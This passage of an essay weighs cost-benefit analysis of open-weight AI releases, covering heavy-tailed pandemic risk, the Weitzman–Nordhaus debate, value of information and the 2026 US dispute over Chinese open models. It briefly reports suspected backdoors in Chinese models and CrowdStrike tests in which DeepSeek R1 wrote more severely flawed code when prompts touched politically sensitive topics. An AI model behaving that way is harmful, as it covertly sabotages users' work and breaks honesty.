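A simulation, like SaferAI's for cyberattacks, varies all the inputs together. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) takes this approach to open-weight releases. It tests 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, such as how fast defenders deploy protections and how much a release's irreversibility counts against it. One input scales the advantage of openness. At the baseline, controlled access produces 0.08 units of benefit and fully open release produces 0.40. Halving the advantage lowers the benefit of fully open release to 0.24, and setting it to zero makes the two options equal.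 The units are abstract, so the model can't supply a dollar figure for the tally.

The mean result of a simulation can be negative even if the median is positive. Suppose an analyst considers five values for the added chance of a pandemic equally likely and keeps the rest of the tally fixed.

| Added yearly chance | Expected damage | Net total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001% | $9m | +$1.15bn |
| 0.0001% | $90m | +$1.07bn |
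| 0.001% | $900m | +$0.26bn |
| 0.01% | $9bn | −$7.84bn |
| 0.1% | $90bn | −$88.84bn |

Three of the five totals are positive and the median is a gain of $0.26 billion, but the mean is a loss of $18.8 billion. The table could therefore support both the claim that open models are probably beneficial and the claim that they do harm on average.

Cost-benefit analysis uses the mean because the median does not reflect how large the losses are in the bad cases. The median would be the same whether the last row were a loss of $8 billion or $8 trillion, so an analyst who reports only the median leaves the catastrophe out of the calculation without saying so.

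### Where does the worst case end?

The mean depends on how bad an outcome the analyst includes. In the next example, open weights add a 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 1 million people. Larger pandemics are less likely, but nobody knows by how much, so the columns show total expected deaths per year if each tenfold increase in death toll makes a pandemic 20, 10 or 5 times less likely.

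| Largest pandemic included | 20 times less likely | 10 times less likely | 5 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 1,750 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,875 | 4,000 | 15,000 |

In the first column the total levels off as rows are added, so the analyst's stopping point matters little, but in the last column each new row adds more than all the rows above it combined. At $3 million per life, the bottom row ranges from $5.6 billion to $45 billion across the columns. All three columns are the same for the smallest pandemic, so we can't tell from data on small outbreaks which one is right.

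Simulations can easily miss rare, extreme losses. If a computer simulates 100,000 years and the yearly chance of a pandemic is 0.001%, there is a 37% chance that it never draws one, and the analyst would then report no pandemic damage. SaferAI's simulations sample possible values of uncertain averages instead of individual years, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that they probably still understate the total when losses are heavy-tailed. It recommends modeling such risks separately.

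### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gave an extreme version of this problem. He proved that under certain assumptions, the value of protection against a catastrophe has no upper limit. He called this the "dismal theorem". Roughly, the argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows how widely future outcomes could vary, so people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations.
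2. The true spread may be larger than the estimate. Allowing for this makes extreme outcomes more likely than an ordinary bell curve would suggest.
3. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. In a standard economic formula, its value rises without limit as consumption falls toward zero.
4. As disasters get worse, the value of a dollar rises faster than the probability falls. People would therefore give up an unlimited amount today to guarantee one unit of consumption in the future.

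More data doesn't solve the problem, because any finite set of observations leaves some doubt about the spread. Weitzman gets a finite answer by assuming that consumption can't fall below a floor. The floor depends on how highly society values its survival, similar to the value of a statistical life but for a whole civilization.

The amount people would give up to avoid a catastrophe depends heavily on the value placed on survival. Weitzman calculates that people would give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, if survival is worth 1,000 times consumption per person. At 100 times, which is closer to estimates for an individual life, his formula gives 33%, and there is no good way to choose between the two multiples.

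Weitzman mentions that the theorem might also apply to threats such as pandemics, biotechnology and "runaway computer systems", but he worried less about them than about climate change. One of his reasons was that evolution has already tried countless genetic combinations, so genes that escape from engineered crops are unlikely to spread far in the wild. That argument is not very reassuring when someone is deliberately trying to make a virus spread.

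### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who built some of the first economic models of climate change, accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions (*An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus, 2009). He developed the criticism in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010).

One of his objections is that the third step leads to absurd decisions. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that it will hit. Real societies accept small risks of ruin when removing them costs too much.

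Nordhaus also points out that a heavy tail is not enough for the theorem to hold. In his simplified version, people's risk aversion must exceed the tail's exponent by more than 1, where a lower exponent means a heavier tail. He estimated exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5, using large falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and a second dataset. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be above 4, which he considers higher than people normally show.

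The margin is not large. With Nordhaus's lowest exponent, a risk aversion of 3.4 would be enough to erase it, and Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, puts the plausible range at about 1.5 to "at least 4". Past recessions and wars may also be a poor guide to a disaster unlike any of them.

A firm upper limit on the damage would also rule out an infinite result. A pandemic has an obvious limit, since it can't kill more than the 8.2 billion people alive. But Weitzman had already argued that a limit replaces infinity with a large number that depends on the limit. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), he added that Nordhaus's own results had the same weakness. Many formulas fit the damage from a few degrees of warming equally well but give very different answers for extreme warming, and Nordhaus had chosen one mainly for convenience.

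Nordhaus's most useful point for open weights is that the theorem doesn't include any policies. A catastrophe matters to a decision only if the decision changes its probability or severity. If a state laboratory could make the worst imaginable virus without an open model, and no amateur could make it even with one, that virus has no bearing on whether to release the model, however many people it would kill. An analyst still has to estimate how severe a pandemic a particular model could help someone cause, but this is a narrower question than how severe a pandemic could be.

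### Do invented inputs make things worse?

Economists have had a similar argument about whether models full of guesses are worth building. In 2013, Robert Pindyck of MIT called the main economic models of climate change "close to useless" for policy, because modelers can choose arbitrary inputs and get almost any result. Nordhaus estimated the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $11, while Nicholas Stern put it at over $200. *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015) attributes most of the gap to the discount rate, so the model adds little once the rate is chosen. The assumed chance of a pandemic has much the same influence on the total for open weights.

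Pindyck also argues that simulation doesn't help if the probabilities are invented. In the example with five equally likely values, the mean was a loss of $18.8 billion. Removing the highest value reduces the loss to $1.3 billion, while adding a sixth value of 1% increases it to $165.5 billion. Running the simulation a million times would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't help decide which set of values is right.

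His larger complaint is that complicated models mislead officials by making opinions look like science. The usual reply is that officials will rely on someone's judgment anyway, and an explicit guess is easier to criticize than a hidden one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adds that numerical predictions can be proved wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase cyber damage tenfold and recorded losses don't change, that is evidence against the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

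This defense works better for fraud and cyberattacks, which happen all the time, than for pandemics. If open weights add a 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic, there is a 99% chance that they won't cause one in the next ten years. If they add 0.001%, the chance is 99.99%. Ten years without such a pandemic would therefore be almost no evidence for one estimate over the other.

Pindyck accepts explicit guesses as long as the calculation is simple. He suggests asking experts for a few catastrophic outcomes and their probabilities. His example has a 20% chance of a 10% fall in GDP, a 10% chance of a 30% fall and a 5% chance of a 50% fall, which gives an expected loss of 7.5% of GDP. For open weights, a similar table of pandemic sizes and the probability a release adds to each would probably be more useful than a large simulation, at least until there is better evidence.

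### What to measure first

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends focusing research where the *value of information* is highest. The value of information is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker learned something first, so it is zero when the information couldn't change the decision. The paper suggests looking for the inputs that most affect the upper end of the risk or on which experts disagree most.

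Suppose a regulator must decide whether to allow open releases of a certain kind of model. Allowing them brings $1.2 billion a year after subtracting the smaller harms. It also adds either a 0.0001% or a 0.01% chance of a pandemic, which the regulator considers equally likely.

| Decision | If the chance is 0.0001% | If the chance is 0.01% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | +$1.11bn | −$7.80bn | −$3.35bn |
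| Forbid | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Without more information, the regulator should forbid the releases. If a study revealed the true chance, the regulator would allow the releases in the first case and gain $1.11 billion. This would happen half the time, so the study is worth up to $555 million for each year the decision lasts.

A perfect study of fraud would have no value for this decision. Even if it showed that open models caused no fraud, the average net benefit of allowing the releases would rise by only about $0.1 billion, and the regulator would still forbid them.

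The study of the pandemic risk also has to be reliable. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time, a reassuring result still leaves a 20% chance that the damage is $9 billion a year. The expected damage is then $1.8 billion a year, which outweighs the benefit, so the regulator would forbid the releases whatever the study found. At 90% reliability, the study is worth about $110 million a year.

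Researchers can't measure the chance of a pandemic directly, but they can measure how much a model helps amateurs with laboratory work, which partly determines that chance. The most useful experiment would probably compare amateurs using an unguarded open model, a well-guarded closed model and no AI on harmless laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those needed to make a pathogen. If the open model helped no more than the closed one, the pandemic entry would shrink a great deal, and the total might turn positive. If the open model helped a lot, the size of the entry would still depend on how many people would try to start a pandemic, which this experiment can't measure.

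## Why the totals change few minds

From July to December 2026, American officials, companies and trade groups argued over whether to restrict open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. Five letters and papers from the dispute contain one dollar estimate of a benefit, none of a harm, and no total, so nobody can say how the participants would have reacted to a full cost-benefit analysis. Research suggests that it would have changed few minds, but that research was on other subjects.

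### The fight over Kimi K3

The dispute began in July, when Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the best American models in several areas. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials had considered several restrictions in 2025. One was to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their technology without a license. Another would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked these plans, but Kimi K3 revived them.

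On July 24, twenty-five companies and other organizations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), against "premature restrictions". Microsoft's later copy of the letter has more than 200 signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, but not Anthropic. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that the administration backed off after the industry's protests and turned to making American models more competitive. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the administration had put no Chinese open-model company on the Entity List for copying American models.

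The government's plan for testing models also kept changing. An executive order in June called for voluntary government tests of advanced models before release. On August 4, officials showed companies a framework that left out open models (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), but said they might include open models later (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report that officials were preparing to cover open models that reached the frontier. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed which models it covered among the unknowns.

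The lobbying continued into December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. The group cited lower AI costs among the benefits (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Officials probably didn't have to publish a cost-benefit analysis for any of this. Since 1981, presidents have ordered agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, but a voluntary framework is not a regulation, and additions to the Entity List normally come without such an analysis.

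### What the documents put numbers on

Four other documents set out positions in the dispute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the industry letter in an Anthropic post. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, asked the commerce secretary to act against Chinese models in a letter of July 29 (Cotton 2026). *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) made the general case of BSA, the trade group. *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, from the think tank American Action Forum, opposed treating open models as a problem.

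| Document | Figures for benefits, harms or use | Main claims without figures |
|---|---|---|
| Industry letter | None | Open models lower costs and help cyber defenders |
| Amodei's reply | None | Attackers may gain more than defenders |
| Cotton's letter | Nearly 80% of US startups build on Chinese models | Chinese models may contain backdoors |
| BSA's August statement | None | Open models bring six kinds of benefit |
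| American Action Forum's paper | $24.8bn of possible savings; several adoption figures | Evidence of added risk is limited |

Cotton's 80% may be far too high. American Action Forum cites a similar figure, but only for developers building with open-source tools, 80% of whom use Chinese ones. If a quarter of startups build with open tools, and 80% of those use Chinese ones, only 20% of all startups do. The two figures may have different origins, but the restriction changes the result so much that Cotton's version needs checking.

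Some evidence of harm is quantified, but not in dollars. Just Security reports that, in tests by the security company CrowdStrike, DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. To put a dollar value on this harm, an analyst would need to know how often programmers mention such topics, how many of the flaws survive review, and how much each one costs.

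### How $24.8 billion lost its caveats

The only dollar estimate in the five documents is Nagle and Yue's figure for what users could have saved in 2025 by switching to open models. Their abstract describes a switch to "superior" open models and says that they extrapolated the result to the whole market. American Action Forum writes that switching could "potentially" save $24.8 billion in 2025. It doesn't mention the extrapolation, which accounts for more than 99% of the figure, or that the simulation moved users only to models with higher benchmark scores.

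Other accounts change the time period. Nagle and Yue estimated savings for one year, at prices that have since changed. MIT Sloan says a switch could save about $25 billion "annually", and ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors* says "billions each year".

American Action Forum also leaves out the paper's estimate of realized savings, which is 20 to 71 times smaller and more relevant to a ban. It then asks policymakers to weigh risks for which the evidence is "limited" and sometimes "speculative" against "demonstrated" benefits, although its largest benefit figure assumes a switch that never happened.

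Something similar happened to the estimates for open-source software. In its summary of the Linux Foundation report, Meta repeats the claim that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much without open-source software, a figure that adds a one-time cost to a single year's spending. Meta also cites McKinsey projections that AI will add $170 billion to $290 billion in advanced manufacturing and $150 billion to $260 billion in health care. These projections are for AI in general, but they appear under a headline about open-source AI.

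### Who gains from the figures?

Meta, which releases open models, paid for the Linux Foundation report, as Nagle (2025) discloses in *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy*, his post announcing it. Nagle co-wrote both the $8.8 trillion and the $24.8 billion studies and, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), is also advising chief economist at the Linux Foundation. The foundation signed the industry letter, as did Mozilla and Vercel, which publish data on the use of open models.

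These ties don't make the estimates wrong. Nagle and Yue published both the small figure and the large one, and explained their method well enough for readers to find its weak points. The bigger problem seems to be that advocates choose which figure to repeat.

Closed developers also have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) argues that a company's business helps predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and were both preparing to go public. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their competitors. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights, and that barring American businesses from using them would not stop criminals.

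A company's commercial interests don't always predict its position. Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models but signed the letter, although The Decoder reports that OpenAI had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. CrowdStrike also signed, despite its findings about DeepSeek's code. A commercial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, such as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.3.

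A social total also cancels out the money that companies care about most. If closed models cost $0.60 per million tokens to run, $19.2 billion of the $24.8 billion would be profit that closed providers lost to their customers. Even if both sides agreed on every number, they would still disagree over who should get that $19.2 billion a year.

### Would better numbers settle it?

Part of the dispute is about facts nobody has measured. According to the industry letter, open models help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more. His example is biology, where a capable model might let someone weaponize a virus quickly, while producing a defense would take years. Neither side gives a probability, though the added chance of a pandemic affects the total more than any other input.

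Amodei wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to answer such questions before release. Tests might bring the two sides closer, though they can't show how many people would try to misuse a model.

Even the person who calculates a dollar figure doesn't always base their conclusion on it. Greenblatt overrode his own damage estimate because of an effect on AI takeover that he had not given a dollar value.

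It may also be that each side puts dollar figures only on the effects it already stresses. American Action Forum fits this pattern, since it favors keeping open models available and gives a dollar figure only for their benefits, but one paper is weak evidence. Supporters of restrictions could have started from the $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI, yet Cotton's letter contains no dollar figures. Most people on both sides gave no dollar estimates.

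### Power, independence and theft

Many of the arguments concern things that are hard to price. The industry letter warns against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". Members of an alliance that Nvidia launched in July, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, warn that restrictions could concentrate power in closed companies and increase dependence on them. Cotton, by contrast, worries about dependence on China.

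The two sides disagree about whether Chinese open models make the United States more or less independent. A company that downloads a model can keep running it whatever Moonshot or Anthropic does later. But the company may still depend on Chinese developers for the next version, and it can't easily rule out a backdoor in the current one. An analyst would have to decide which effect is larger before putting a price on the net effect.

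A break-even figure could still be useful. Suppose banning Chinese models cost American users $500 million a year, or about $1.50 per resident. Congress could then ask whether the extra security was worth $1.50 per person each year, without having to calculate its exact value. Someone who thinks the ban makes the country less secure would reject it even if it cost nothing.

The calculation hardly includes Amodei's main worry, which is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military domination or repression. He calls it irrelevant whether such a government's models have open weights, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret. If he is right, this danger belongs in an analysis of chip exports, which he wants to restrict, rather than one of open release.

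Claims about rights cause a different problem, because they can affect which benefits people are willing to count. CEPA says that the case for banning Chinese models rests partly on the allegation that their developers stole American technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, and called the theft of American technology "unacceptable". Someone who considers such training theft may refuse to count cheap models as a benefit, much as the UK government ignores a fraudster's gain. But most of the gain here goes to customers who did nothing wrong, so ignoring it is harder to justify.

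### Trades that people refuse

Cotton writes that American companies "should never jeopardize our security for higher profits". If "never" is taken literally, no saving could justify any added risk, so a cost-benefit analysis is pointless.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls such choices *taboo trade-offs*, in which people must exchange something they consider sacred, such as a life, for money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), he and his colleagues described a hospital administrator who could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or spend the money on other hospital needs. Participants condemned the administrator for refusing the transplant. When he chose to save the boy, they still thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide. When he had to choose between two children, they thought better of him if he took a long time.

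If people react to open models in the same way, an official who publishes a monetary value for the harm from fake sexual images of children could lose the public's trust just by doing the calculation. That would be more likely if critics objected that a large enough saving could then cancel the harm to a child. Nobody seems to have tested whether people react this way to open models.

Tetlock also argued that such refusals can be shallow. People know that money is limited, and will often accept a trade if it is described as a choice between two moral goods. The industry letter does something like this by presenting open models as a way to protect against cyberattacks, which puts security on both sides of the trade. Cotton sets security against profit, which makes the same trade sound much worse. But he is more flexible than his "never" suggests, because he also wants cheap American open models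 for uses where price matters more than ability.

### Do people read the numbers by group?

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues argued that people use their reasoning skills to defend their group's views. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), they gave about 1,100 American adults a table of results to interpret. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. Users improved less often than the others, 75% compared with 84%, but the cream looks effective because 223 is the largest number in the table.

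Participants who were good with numbers did better at this task. Kahan's team then presented the same numbers as data on how a handgun ban affected crime. The more numerate participants now did well mainly when the correct answer fit their politics, so they were more divided than the less numerate ones. If this pattern held for other topics, publishing a better estimate of the costs and benefits of open models could make the most numerate readers disagree more.

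Later studies cast doubt on the link with numeracy. Ballarini and Sloman did not reproduce it in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017). Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no such link in *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample* (2023). Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) also argued that such experiments often can't separate loyalty to a group from beliefs people already hold. Someone who has read ten good studies of handgun bans, for example, has a sensible reason to doubt one table that contradicts them.

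Party loyalty doesn't explain the dispute over open models well either. Sacks, who advises a Republican White House, defended open models, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested sanctions over Kimi K3. Cotton, a Republican, wanted to ban government contractors from using Chinese models. Commercial interest explains more of the split between companies, though it can't explain every signature.

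People may have judged arguments by who made them. The Next Web quotes Kai-Fu Lee, who founded a Chinese open-model company, as saying that who did not sign the letter was "far more interesting" than who did. This could be bias, but knowing who profits from a claim is also useful when the claim comes without data.

### Has it changed decisions elsewhere?

The US government has decades of experience with cost-benefit analysis in other areas. Robert Hahn and the finance professor Paul Tetlock reviewed the evidence in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (2008). They found little sign that the analyses had greatly improved regulation in general, partly because many were poor. They still thought analysis worth doing, because it costs little compared with a major rule, and a few improvements could cover the cost of all the other analyses.

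Case studies are more favorable. *Economic Analyses at EPA* (1997), edited by Richard Morgenstern, examined 12 environmental rules and concluded that analysis had helped improve all of them. Many of the contributors had worked on the rules, so they may have overrated its influence.

In *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (1992), Maureen Cropper and her colleagues statistically analyzed the EPA's decisions between 1975 and 1989 on whether to ban particular uses of pesticides. The agency was more likely to ban a use that posed a greater cancer risk, and less likely to ban one that was worth more to farmers. Comments from environmental groups and growers also affected its decisions. This suggests that officials respond to both costs and lobbying. However, the law already required them to weigh risks against benefits, and the study can't show that a published total changed anyone's mind.

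The best-known success of cost-benefit analysis is the limit on lead in gasoline. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration considered loosening it. The EPA then calculated that a much stricter limit would have benefits well above its costs, and in 1985 it cut the allowed amount from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1. Its analysts had records showing that the lead in people's blood rose and fell with sales of leaded gasoline. No comparable records link downloads of open models to fraud, cyberattacks or attempts to make a virus.

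### Sunstein against Ackerman and Heinzerling

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, defends the method in *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018). He argues that calculating a rule's consequences is a check on people's fears, which follow vivid events more than actual risks, and on organized groups, which can push officials into bad rules. He also thinks many disputes that seem to be about values are really about facts, so people with very different politics may support the same rule once they learn that it saves many lives at little cost.

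The economist Frank Ackerman and the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling attack cost-benefit analysis in *Priceless* (2004). They object to treating lives and health as goods for sale, and to discounting, which can make harm to future generations look trivial. They also argue that a total doesn't show who suffers, and that technical language makes political choices look neutral. In practice, they say, analysts leave out the benefits of regulation that can't be priced.

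Sunstein's case is most convincing for fraud and cyberattacks, where better records could correct people's impressions. He accepts that some effects are hard to price, and favors break-even calculations for them. But the illustrative tally for open models is a good example of what Ackerman and Heinzerling object to. It counts fake sexual images of children as a loss of $8 million a year, which a 1% rise in users' savings would offset. A reader who looks only at the total would not know that this figure covers only 397 reports.

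Lead is also one of the critics' best examples. *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions* (2005), by Ackerman, Heinzerling and Rachel Massey, argues that the first limits on lead in gasoline, in the 1970s, would probably have failed a cost-benefit test because the data used in the later analysis did not exist yet. A regulator who insisted on a favorable total would have acted about a decade late. Refiners could still take lead out of gasoline after such a delay, but no regulator can recall a model's weights once they are released.
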